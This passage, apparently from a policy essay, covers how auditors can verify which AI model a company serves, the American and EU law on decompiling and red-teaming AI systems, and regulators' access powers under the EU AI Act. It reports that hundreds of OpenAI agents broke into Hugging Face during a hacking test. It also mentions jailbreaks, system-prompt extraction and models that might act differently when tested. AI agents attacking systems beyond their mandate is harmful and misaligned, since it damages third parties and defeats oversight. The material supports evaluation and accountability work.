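A zero-knowledge proof could let a company show which weights produced an answer without revealing them. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later find different weights that match it. For each answer, the company produces a proof that running the committed weights on the prompt gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

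Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can choose a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether A × (B × *r*) equals C × *r*. This test takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. The checker must see the tables to run this version, but zero-knowledge systems apply related random checks to numbers that stay hidden.

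Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024 Gao and colleagues considered the technique too slow for large language models, citing a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Proving has become much faster since 2022. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) proved one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reported about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so a 500-token answer would take nearly 21 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but Kimi K3 is far larger than any of these models.

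A company could commit to all its answers each day and prove only those an auditor picks at random. Catching a 1% substitution rate with 95% confidence would still take about 300 proofs, or more than 6,000 hours of computing at the 2025 speed.

The proof covers only the calculation that the company includes in it. If the company includes only the model, the operator can still add a system prompt beforehand or filter the reply afterwards. The commitment also has to match the one for the model that auditors evaluated, or the proof will be for a model they did not evaluate.

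### Running the evaluation on attested hardware

Attested hardware, which signs a statement of what software it has loaded, does a similar job with much less computing overhead. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA chip with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output from 971 tokens a second to 943, or by less than 3%. However, users have to trust the chip.

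An evaluation can run on such hardware too. The auditor supplies the test questions and the company supplies the weights, and neither sees the other's material. The protected machine runs the test and signs a record containing the results and the hashes of the model and the questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a working prototype that tested Llama 3.1.

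Readers of an ordinary evaluation report have to trust that the company or its auditor did not change the model or leave out bad answers. An attested record removes much of that need. A zero-knowledge proof would also remove the need to trust the chip, but it would take thousands of times as much computation. Customers can connect the attested result to the service they use only if the service also runs on attested hardware and reports the same model hash.

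### Audrey Tang's three steps

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, combined several of these techniques in a 2026 proposal, after SpaceXAI invited Tang to help publish X's "For You" system. Tang was concerned that releasing the weights in use could help fraudsters and still wouldn't establish which system the company had released.

In the first step, the company includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's name, and uses deterministic inference so that others can replay its answers. If the company changes the model and updates the hash, customers will know. But a dishonest company could publish the hash of one model and run another, so someone has to replay answers or check an attestation. While the weights are secret, outsiders can't replay the answers themselves.

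The hash also has to cover the right things. Tang's template is the list of hashed components that identifies an ordinary software release. If the list includes only the weights, the company can change the system prompt or the filters without changing the model's name. If it includes everything, the name might change several times a day, and auditors would have to work out which changes affect safety. Even Apple's Private Cloud Compute lacks reproducible builds, so Tang is too generous in describing them as the norm for proprietary operating systems.

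In the second step, the company runs its pre-release safety evaluation on attested hardware and keeps a permanent record of the complete transcripts, input hashes and attestation. If the hardware is sound, the company can't quietly delete a bad answer from that run. It could still run the evaluation ten times and publish the best result, unless a public log records each run before it begins. The record also can't show that the questions were good, or that the model would behave the same way if it couldn't tell it was being tested.

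In the third step, the company places an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow with a third party and commits to a schedule for releasing it. Tang's example of a release condition is that public models have overtaken the system on every risk the company tracks. After release, anyone could check the hash, replay the evaluation and search the weights for problems that the original evaluators missed. Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs for the period before release.

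This would deter cheating, because a company that had secretly served a different model would risk exposure later. Customers would need to have kept the answers they received, preferably signed by the company so that it couldn't call them forgeries. The discovery might come years after the harm. A company could also delay publication by disputing whether public models have overtaken the old one, as the release condition requires.

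The escrow holder should replay some answers when the copy of the model arrives, because a matching hash doesn't show that the file is the model in service. The copy must also include the serving software and a record of the hardware. Without compatible chips, people who open it years later might get different answers even from an honest company's model, and be unable to tell whether the company had cheated.

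## When may an outsider lawfully decompile, test and publish?

Several of the methods described so far can get an auditor sued. Decompiling a client involves copying someone else's program, extracting a model from a phone may require breaking encryption, and sending a chatbot thousands of dangerous requests usually violates its terms of service.

Five kinds of law matter here, and an act that one permits may still break another. Copyright restricts copying, adapting and distributing code. It applies to everyone, including people who never accepted a licence, but it doesn't protect facts about what a program does. Anti-circumvention rules forbid breaking digital locks such as encryption. Contracts, including licences and terms of service, bind only the people who agreed to them, but they can forbid things that copyright allows. Computer-misuse law punishes entering a computer without authorisation.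 Trade-secret law protects confidential information from people who obtain it improperly.

### American copyright and contract law

The United States has no specific copyright rule on decompilation. Courts apply the general defence of fair use, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade had decompiled Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. A federal appeals court held that this was fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the unprotected functions in the code and no other way to access them. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same court held that it was also fair use for Connectix to copy the PlayStation's built-in software repeatedly while developing a program to play PlayStation games on a computer. The finished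 program contained none of Sony's code.

Both defendants competed with the company whose code they copied. A researcher who decompiles a client to see whether it uploads private files should have a stronger case, since the copyright statute names criticism and research among the purposes that can be fair. A damaging report may reduce the company's sales, but courts count only the harm from copies that replace the original. A company that has published its source might argue that the researcher could have read that instead, but the researcher would answer that only the binary shows what users are running.

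Publishing a finding is safer than publishing code. Stating that a program uploads whole projects infringes nobody's copyright, however the researcher found out. Publishing copies of the code can infringe copyright, and a company can often get them taken down without suing, as Anthropic did after the Claude Code leak.

A licence can still forbid what fair use allows. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), Harold Bowers sold a design tool under a packaged licence that banned reverse engineering, and Baystate, a competitor, reverse engineered it anyway. The appeals court upheld the claim for breach of contract and held that copyright law did not override the ban. One judge dissented because he thought this let any vendor remove fair use rights by adding a term to a packaged licence. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), a different appeals court refused to enforce a ban on decompilation that relied on a Louisiana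 statute, because the statute conflicted with federal copyright law. The Supreme Court has not settled whether federal copyright law overrides such bans.

How much the researcher could owe depends partly on the kind of claim. A company suing for breach of contract usually has to prove its loss, but the owner of a registered copyright can claim up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement without proving any loss.

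Contract terms that forbid publication are easier to challenge. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they could not publish reviews without its consent. Since 2016 the Consumer Review Fairness Act has also voided terms in standard consumer contracts that stop individuals from reviewing a product. The act covers "performance assessments", which are close to what an auditor writes, but it doesn't protect a consultant who has negotiated a confidentiality agreement.

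### Breaking a digital lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately forbids supplying tools designed for this. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, but not from the ban on tools.

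One exemption allows good-faith security researchers to break the lock on a program if it runs on a lawfully acquired device, or on someone else's computer with the owner's or operator's permission. Their sole purpose must be to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to promote security or safety. The exemption does not protect them against claims under other laws.

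This leaves a gap for AI research. The exemption covers a researcher who breaks the encryption on a model stored on her own phone to look for ways hackers could steal users' data. It probably doesn't cover her if she does so to find out whether the model treats black and white users differently, because bias isn't obviously a security flaw.

### The request that the Copyright Office refused

In the 2024 round, researchers and their allies asked for a new exemption for studying the trustworthiness of AI systems, including bias and harmful output. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against it in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), mainly because section 1201 probably didn't apply to the research they described. Suzy Wilson of the Office, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said the refusal was not a statement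 about the policy behind the research.

The head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, went through three obstacles that hosted services put in researchers' way:

- Accounts. A login does control access, but a researcher who uses a valid password isn't circumventing it, even if the terms of service forbid the use. Most district courts that have considered the question agree. The same goes for opening a new account after a ban.
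- Rate limits. These require users to refrain from sending too many requests, and don't ask for any key or code. A script that waits before trying again is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- Safeguards against harmful output. A nearly unlimited variety of prompts passes through them in normal use, so they don't lock anything. A jailbreak prompt, which is worded to get round a model's refusals, goes through the same processing as any other prompt.

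The Register also thought that an exemption would not remove the practical obstacle, the company's control of the service. One research group had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts got its accounts suspended. The image generator Midjourney banned an artist who was studying whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts and lost those too, along with his subscription fees, but finished the project. Nobody had threatened him with section 1201, and an exemption would not have restored his accounts.

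This reasoning seems right about bans. It also helps researchers more than one might expect from a refusal, because the Register found that all four fair-use factors would favour the research if the question had to be decided. She was also concerned that granting the exemption might imply that similar research without one was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt the model had been trained not to reveal would be circumvention. The Register considered this unlikely. NTIA also asked her to confirm that the existing exemption for security research covers at least some research on biased or discriminatory output. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption.

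Courts don't have to follow the Register's reading. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, welcome it as something researchers can cite if a company threatens them, but stress that it is not an exemption. They think breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security probably remains illegal.

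For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research among the renewal requests, so that exemption should continue until October 2030. The office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It set deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence, 22 February 2027 for opponents' responses and 22 March for final replies.

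### American computer-misuse and trade-secret law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under it if they suffer enough loss. For years, researchers feared that breaking a website's terms of service might violate the Act.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) removed much of that fear. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system and his motive didn't matter. A researcher with a valid account who sends forbidden prompts is in a similar position. But the court left open whether a written policy without a technical barrier can put part of a computer off limits.

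A ban makes a researcher's legal position less certain. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban may therefore be safe under section 1201, on the Register's reading, but still risk a CFAA claim.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the researchers' rights project disclose.io, traces this policy to years of discussion between prosecutors and hackers. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it defines research in terms of security flaws.

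Auditors increasingly use AI agents to run their tests, and a ruling of 4 August 2026 bears on who is responsible for what those agents do. Amazon had won an order against Perplexity, whose browser could shop on Amazon on a user's instructions. The appeals court lifted the order and held that the user, not the company that made the agent, accesses the site. As *Policy Pulse* points out, auditors therefore can't blame the tool for unauthorised access. The court left Amazon free to pursue contract and tort claims.

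Trade-secret law restricts decompiling less. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret, but breaking a promise of confidentiality is. Someone who finds a function by decompiling a program they bought is therefore usually in a better legal position than a reviewer who reads about it under a confidentiality agreement.

### What a contract cannot take away in the European Union

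The EU's Software Directive, adopted in 1991 and reissued in 2009, sets out what users may do with a program and which of those rights a contract cannot take away.

Article 5(3) lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works to determine the ideas behind it, while doing things they are entitled to do, such as loading and running it. Article 6 allows decompilation only where it is indispensable for making another program work with this one. Article 8 voids any contract term that takes away either right, or the right in Article 5(2) to make a necessary back-up copy.

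The right to observe and test is the useful one for auditors. It should cover cereblab's recordings of Grok Build's traffic. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a licence could not limit the purposes for which a lawful user studies a program by observing and testing it, and that copyright does not protect a program's functions.

The right to decompile is much narrower than fair use. An auditor who wants to know whether a client spies on people is not building a compatible program, so Article 6 doesn't apply. Even someone who qualifies may decompile only the necessary parts, and may share the information only where compatibility requires it.

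In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the court held that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors under Article 5(1), without meeting the conditions of Article 6. To switch off a faulty function, a Belgian government recruitment office had decompiled part of a program supplied by Top System. A contract can regulate how errors are corrected, for example by requiring the buyer to ask the supplier for a repair, but can't rule out correction altogether. The buyer may use the decompiled code only to correct errors.

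The judgment defines an error as a defect that stops the program from being used as intended, such as a crash when a client opens a large file. A client that secretly uploads files may be doing what its maker intended, so a court might say that it has no error to correct. An auditor could argue that the user's purpose is what counts, and the user never intended the client to upload anything. No court seems to have decided whose purpose counts.

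Changing a program's settings may be easier to justify. In *Sony v Datel* (2024), the court held that software that altered values in a console's memory without changing the game's code did not infringe the game's copyright. By the same reasoning, an auditor could probably switch a client's upload setting on and off while the program runs.

For programs, the EU's rules on digital locks are less strict than section 1201. The Software Directive restricts the marketing of tools whose only purpose is to remove a program's protection, but doesn't itself ban a researcher from removing it. A stricter 2001 directive bans circumvention for other kinds of work.

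The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows people to acquire a trade secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. A valid contract can remove this freedom. The directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, which could help an auditor who has found an illegal function. According to the preamble of the EU's directive on attacks against information systems, breaking terms of service should not by itself be a crime.

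British law still follows the Software Directive closely, and likewise voids contract terms that forbid people to observe and test a program they have the right to use. Researchers are less well protected under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which was passed without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

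### The trains that would not start

Some Impuls regional trains, made by the Polish manufacturer Newag, would not start after visits to independent repair shops. Repairers hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who analysed the trains' software and got them running again. In 2023 the group reported that the software was programmed to lock a train under certain conditions. According to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), one condition counted the days a train had stood idle, and another used GPS to detect that it was at a competitor's workshop. Rolling Stock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* also describes a lock after a million kilometres.

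The finding mattered to passengers, the railways that owned the trains and the authorities. Poland's competition office opened an inquiry, and prosecutors took up the case. Newag denies using its trains' software to punish outside repairs, and argues that third-party interference could endanger passengers.

Newag has also sued the repair firm, SPS, and individual members of Dragon Sector. The first case, for copyright infringement, opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024, according to Woźniak in *Newag admits*. By March 2026 Newag had brought two cases, seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* gives the claims as $1.7 million and $1.36 million. SPS has been preparing its own claim, for an apology and for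 the time the trains stood idle.

The researchers appear to have good answers on copyright. A train that won't start is unfit for its intended purpose, so its owner can rely on *Top System* much more easily than the user of a spying client could. It would make little sense to let the owner correct the fault but not hire experts to do it. Woźniak also reports that Newag has admitted that Dragon Sector did not modify the software, so the company's remaining objection is to the analysis itself. Newag's best point may be that the researchers later described their results in public, since the court in *Top System* limited what a buyer may do with decompiled code. However, describing what a function does is different from publishing its code.

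None of this has protected the researchers from the lawsuits. Both cases were still going in March 2026, more than two years after they published, and each person sued has to pay for a defence against claims for sums that few individuals could ever pay. Nobody can count how many findings the lawsuits have suppressed, because a researcher who hears about them and decides not to publish leaves no record.

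### Does copyright protect weights?

Nobody knows for certain when an outsider may lawfully decompile, test and publish. The U.S. Copyright Office said in 2024 that the question "has not been conclusively determined" for generative models, and avoided having to answer it.

The argument against copyright in a model's weights is that copyright covers human expression, whereas an automatic process sets the weights. American law also defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions, and a table of numbers may not qualify, although the code that uses the table does. The argument for copyright is that the weights result from people's choices of data, network design and training method, somewhat as a photograph results from where the photographer points the camera. The comparison is weak, because a photographer can usually foresee the picture, while developers have to test a model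 to find out what it does.

The EU has a separate right for databases, which rewards investment in collecting existing material. It may not help developers much, because training creates the weights instead of collecting them.

If model weights have no copyright, section 1201 doesn't protect the weights themselves, though it may still protect the program around them. A licence like Moonshot's would then work only as a contract. Someone who got a copy from a friend and never accepted the terms could ignore them, and the accounting firm that Mistral's licence shuts out might lawfully run Devstral 2. If weights do have copyright, anyone who copies them outside the licence's terms needs a defence such as fair use. Trade secret law protects secret weights in either case.

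A developer's own copyright is also separate from the copyright in the works it trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while a London court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it.

### Four acts under two legal systems

The table applies these rules to four things an auditor might want to do. It shows the most likely outcome for each and does not replace legal advice.

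| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting ten lines of reference-only code in a report | Probably fair use, but a licence that forbids sharing any part of the code may still bind the auditor | Unsettled: the general exception for quotation may not cover programs. A contract can forbid quoting |
| Restoring a minified client | Probably fair use, and no lock to break. Unsettled: whether a licence can forbid it | Running the client and recording its traffic is allowed whatever the contract says. Unsettled: whether tidying minified code counts as decompilation |
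| Extracting a model from a phone | If the model is encrypted, allowed for security research but probably not for research on bias. Unsettled: copyright in weights | Allowed under trade-secret law unless a valid contract forbids it. Unsettled: copyright in weights, and which rule on digital locks applies |
| Probing a hosted model against its terms of service | Probably no breach of section 1201, and probably none of the CFAA with a valid account. Unsettled: new accounts after a ban. The company can close the account or sue for breach of contract | Unlikely to be a crime on that basis alone. The company can close the account or sue for breach of contract |

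An auditor can avoid most of the problems of quoting the code by describing it in words, even under terms as strict as those for Apple's cryptography library.

Web browsers have built-in tools that restore the layout of minified code, so it is hard to argue that a company has locked the code by minifying it. European law is less clear because the Software Directive reserves to the owner any "translation, adaptation, arrangement and any other alteration" of a program, and inserting line breaks is arguably an alteration. The wording leaves open the strange result that an auditor could read a long line of code but not break it into shorter ones.

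In Europe, the rules for extracting an encrypted model depend on how the law classifies its weights. If the weights count as part of a computer program, the more lenient rule on locks applies. If they are another kind of copyright work, the stricter 2001 directive applies, and a researcher who breaks the encryption may be liable. If they have no copyright, neither rule protects the weights themselves. An auditor in the United States also has to be careful about publishing the extraction tool. Ygvar's instructions for NeuralHash let many other people test Apple's model, but similar instructions for breaking an encrypted model might count as supplying a circumvention tool, which the research exemption doesn't cover.

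Hosted models are the one case where Europe's strong user rights offer little protection. Article 5(3) applies to people entitled to use a copy of a program, and the customer of a hosted chatbot has no copy of the model. What testing is allowed therefore depends on the contract, and most contracts let the company close an account much faster than a court could order it restored.

### A safe harbour for researchers

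*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two commitments. The first is a legal commitment not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and the second is a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for doing so. More than 100 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter backing the proposal.

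The technical promise matters more for hosted models, as the paper suggests when it warns that legal protection would not prevent suspensions. It is also harder to keep, because a company's automatic systems may flag a researcher who repeatedly asks for instructions to make a weapon, and a terrorist can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers beforehand, so that companies could not just favour friendly ones. They also suggested giving suspended users a proper appeal.

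Companies may also hesitate because criminals could use a published jailbreak until it is fixed, and because research uses expensive computing time. The U.S. Copyright Office raised the concern about computing costs for research on other people's servers, and suggested that these costs could make companies less willing to offer free or cheap services. In the same proceeding, an association of app developers warned of damage to "all software markets". The cost objection is the weakest, since researchers could pay for their queries like anyone else. The risk of impostors posing as researchers is serious, but it is a reason to check researchers' identities, and refusing all outside tests would not stop impostors from using ordinary accounts.

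By 2026, companies had mostly adopted policies narrower than the proposal. Many promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws, but according to Geiger and Chopra, these policies generally exclude problems like bias and toxic output. Google's reward programme for flaws in its AI products, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report bad content through the products themselves. OpenAI has paid selected outsiders to look for jailbreaks that would extract dangerous biological information, but required them to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential, so the public could learn only what OpenAI chose to disclose.

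HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive any terms of service that would forbid it. This comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it doesn't protect people who test the products of companies that haven't adopted it, which may be the products that most need testing.

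A statute could cover such companies too, though it would be difficult to draft. In July 2026 Latvia's defence ministry published a draft law that would let researchers probe the systems of essential service providers for vulnerabilities, and would stop the providers from narrowing that right through their own terms. But the protection would depend partly on what happens to the system, and *Policy Pulse* objects that a researcher could follow every rule and still lose it because a fragile server crashed. The draft also leaves the criminal code unchanged. A month before it appeared, Latvian police opened a criminal case against Elvis Strazdiņš, a security expert who had publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company.

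## What can regulators and appointed auditors see that the public cannot?

The law can require a company to open its systems to a regulator, so the regulator doesn't need a safe harbour. An auditor hired or invited by the company has permission under a contract. Both may see things that companies seldom publish, such as the weights of a closed model, the settings on its servers and the results of the company's own tests. But they usually have to keep the material secret, so other researchers can't repeat their work.

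Under the European Union's AI Act, as Margoni and King (2026) describe it, sensitive information goes to narrow audiences in confidence, while information essential to public accountability goes to everyone. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally give the authorities technical documentation on request. The public gets only a summary of what the developer used for training.

### Source code as a last resort

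The Act has special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also checks toy safety, enforce these requirements. *Article 74*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's site, gives them full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as their tasks require.

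Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

Suppose a system ranks women below equally qualified men. The authority can examine the training data and run the system on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the data explain the gap, the authority probably doesn't need the code. Otherwise, a rule in the code may be responsible, and the authority has a good reason to ask to see the code.

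This order makes sense for a trained model, because most of its behaviour comes from the data and the weights, although Article 74 doesn't mention weights. The order works less well for hidden functions like the one in New York's DNA software, because an authority that sees nothing odd in its tests may never read the code.

The authorities can't make much use of this power yet, because a July 2026 law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, an authority can hardly argue that it needs source code to check compliance.

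### What trade agreements forbid

Governments have also limited their power to demand source code by treaty. They mainly wanted to stop other countries from making foreign software companies hand over their code as the price of entering the market. Three agreements show how much the wording varies:

| Agreement | What a government may not do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada), Article 19.16 | Require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software | A regulator or court may require it for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure |
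| CPTPP (members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom), Article 14.17 | Require source code on similar conditions, but only for mass-market software | Critical infrastructure, negotiated contracts, and orders to change code so that it complies with the law |
| EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, Article 207 | Require source code from the other side's companies | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public's safety online |

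A law requiring every foreign AI company to deposit its code with a regulator before selling anything would probably breach the USMCA, but a regulator investigating a particular accident could demand the same code. The CPTPP's article on source code has no exception for investigations, so a regulator would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions or argue that a demand made during an investigation isn't a condition of sale.

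None of these clauses mentions weights, and a file of trained numbers isn't source code in the ordinary sense. Governments therefore probably still have the right to demand weights, which reveal more than code about how a model behaves. No trade tribunal seems to have ruled on the question.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, took such clauses into account when it drafted the AI Act. A press report, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, describes internal documents that the law professor Kristina Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents show that the Commission's trade department made several requests about the draft to its digital policy department. According to the press report, a digital trade agreement was the basis for restricting authorities' and external auditors' access to source code.

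### Access as deep as an employee's

The European Commission has wider powers over general-purpose models. *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information it has already requested is insufficient to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. Systemic risks are risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it may request source code without meeting the two conditions in Article 74. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

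The European Commission later set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while the model is answering. Its access may extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. The company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection.

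With access to the hosting infrastructure, evaluators could check whether a company is running the model it claims to run, which Folha, Bax and the buyers of resold models couldn't determine from outside. Evaluators could hash the weights loaded on the live servers and compare the result with the hash of the model they tested. They would need to choose the servers themselves, without notice, because a company could prepare a few for the visit.

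The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A company that kept the test questions could train its next model on them, or recognise the evaluators' requests and treat them differently. The evaluators would still need some way to confirm that logging is off.

Before appointing experts, the Commission has to consider their ties to AI companies, including shared staff or ownership and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission might struggle to find experts, because much of the experience in testing closed models comes from working with their developers.

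Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page adds public and national security to the interests they must protect. The authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The same rule applies to appointed experts. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but if someone disputes a finding two years later, the evaluators may have nothing left to re-examine. Researchers face a similar problem under Apple's 90-day licence.

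This secrecy has limits. Margoni and King point out that Article 78 is subject to the exceptions in EU trade-secret law for lawful disclosure and the public interest. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2024 German competition case in which the Federal Supreme Court ruled that disclosure of trade secrets must be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". If courts apply the same test to AI, a regulator could probably publish the share of dangerous requests a model answered while withholding the prompts.

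When the Commission proposes to fine a company, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, provided they don't pass it on, even to the company. This lets them challenge an evaluation that was too harsh, but independent researchers have no right to see the file, so they can't check whether an evaluation was too lenient.

### Which open models are exempt

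According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of some open models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Qualifying developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

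Models with systemic risk don't qualify, however open they are. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Every developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence counts as "free and open-source" only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires another licence above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Reference-only terms therefore fail, and so do source-available terms that restrict modification or redistribution.

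Many open-weight licences fail too, including those for Kimi K3 and Devstral 2, because of their terms for large firms. Moonshot's earlier licence for Kimi K2 is a harder case. It only requires very successful products to display the model's name, which resembles the author credit that the guidelines allow. But the requirement applies above a certain number of users or amount of revenue, and the guidelines are against usage restrictions with such thresholds.

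The Commission's guidelines are more lenient than the Open Source Initiative on one point, because they allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. A carefully written "responsible AI" licence could therefore count as open source under the AI Act but not under the Open Source Definition. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

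An exempt developer doesn't have to document how it trained and tested the model or the results of its evaluations, and auditors can't learn these from the weights. The AI Office can still ask questions, but the developer may have no documents to provide.

A company doesn't qualify for the exemption by making its client open source, because Article 53 is about the model. SpaceXAI's open-source licence for Grok Build, for example, covers only the program on the user's machine.

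### What evaluators have had so far

In the US, Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. A register can show the public who the auditors are, but doesn't by itself give anyone access to a company's files. An audit's value depends on what the auditor may examine. Documents and interviews may be enough to find out whether a company followed its own safety procedures, but checking how a model behaves requires access to the model.

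Most access so far has been voluntary, on terms the company sets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examined published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators can often make only black-box queries. They receive little technical information, often can't verify it, and have days to work instead of weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

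Some conditions have improved for a few evaluators, who have had more time and have been able to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. That reasoning can show whether the model did poorly on a test because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

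- **AL1:** black-box queries and minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2:** some internal data, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words, with substantial information about the model. This would suit a model much more capable than the last.
- **AL3:** full access to the model's internals, including fine-tuning, with comprehensive information. This would suit cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

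They believe AL1 matches what the code calls "best practice". If the Commission agreed, a company could meet that standard without letting anyone look inside its model, which seems a weak standard for a system that might be dangerous.

An investigation in August 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined what OpenAI's agents had done when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from the evidence at Hugging Face alone, and a reader who doubts METR's count would need the records METR used to repeat it.

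### Reasons for secrecy

Some requests for access give evaluators and competitors the same advantage. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, and the true rate is 10%. To estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 3,500 sampled answers:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² ≈ 3,457

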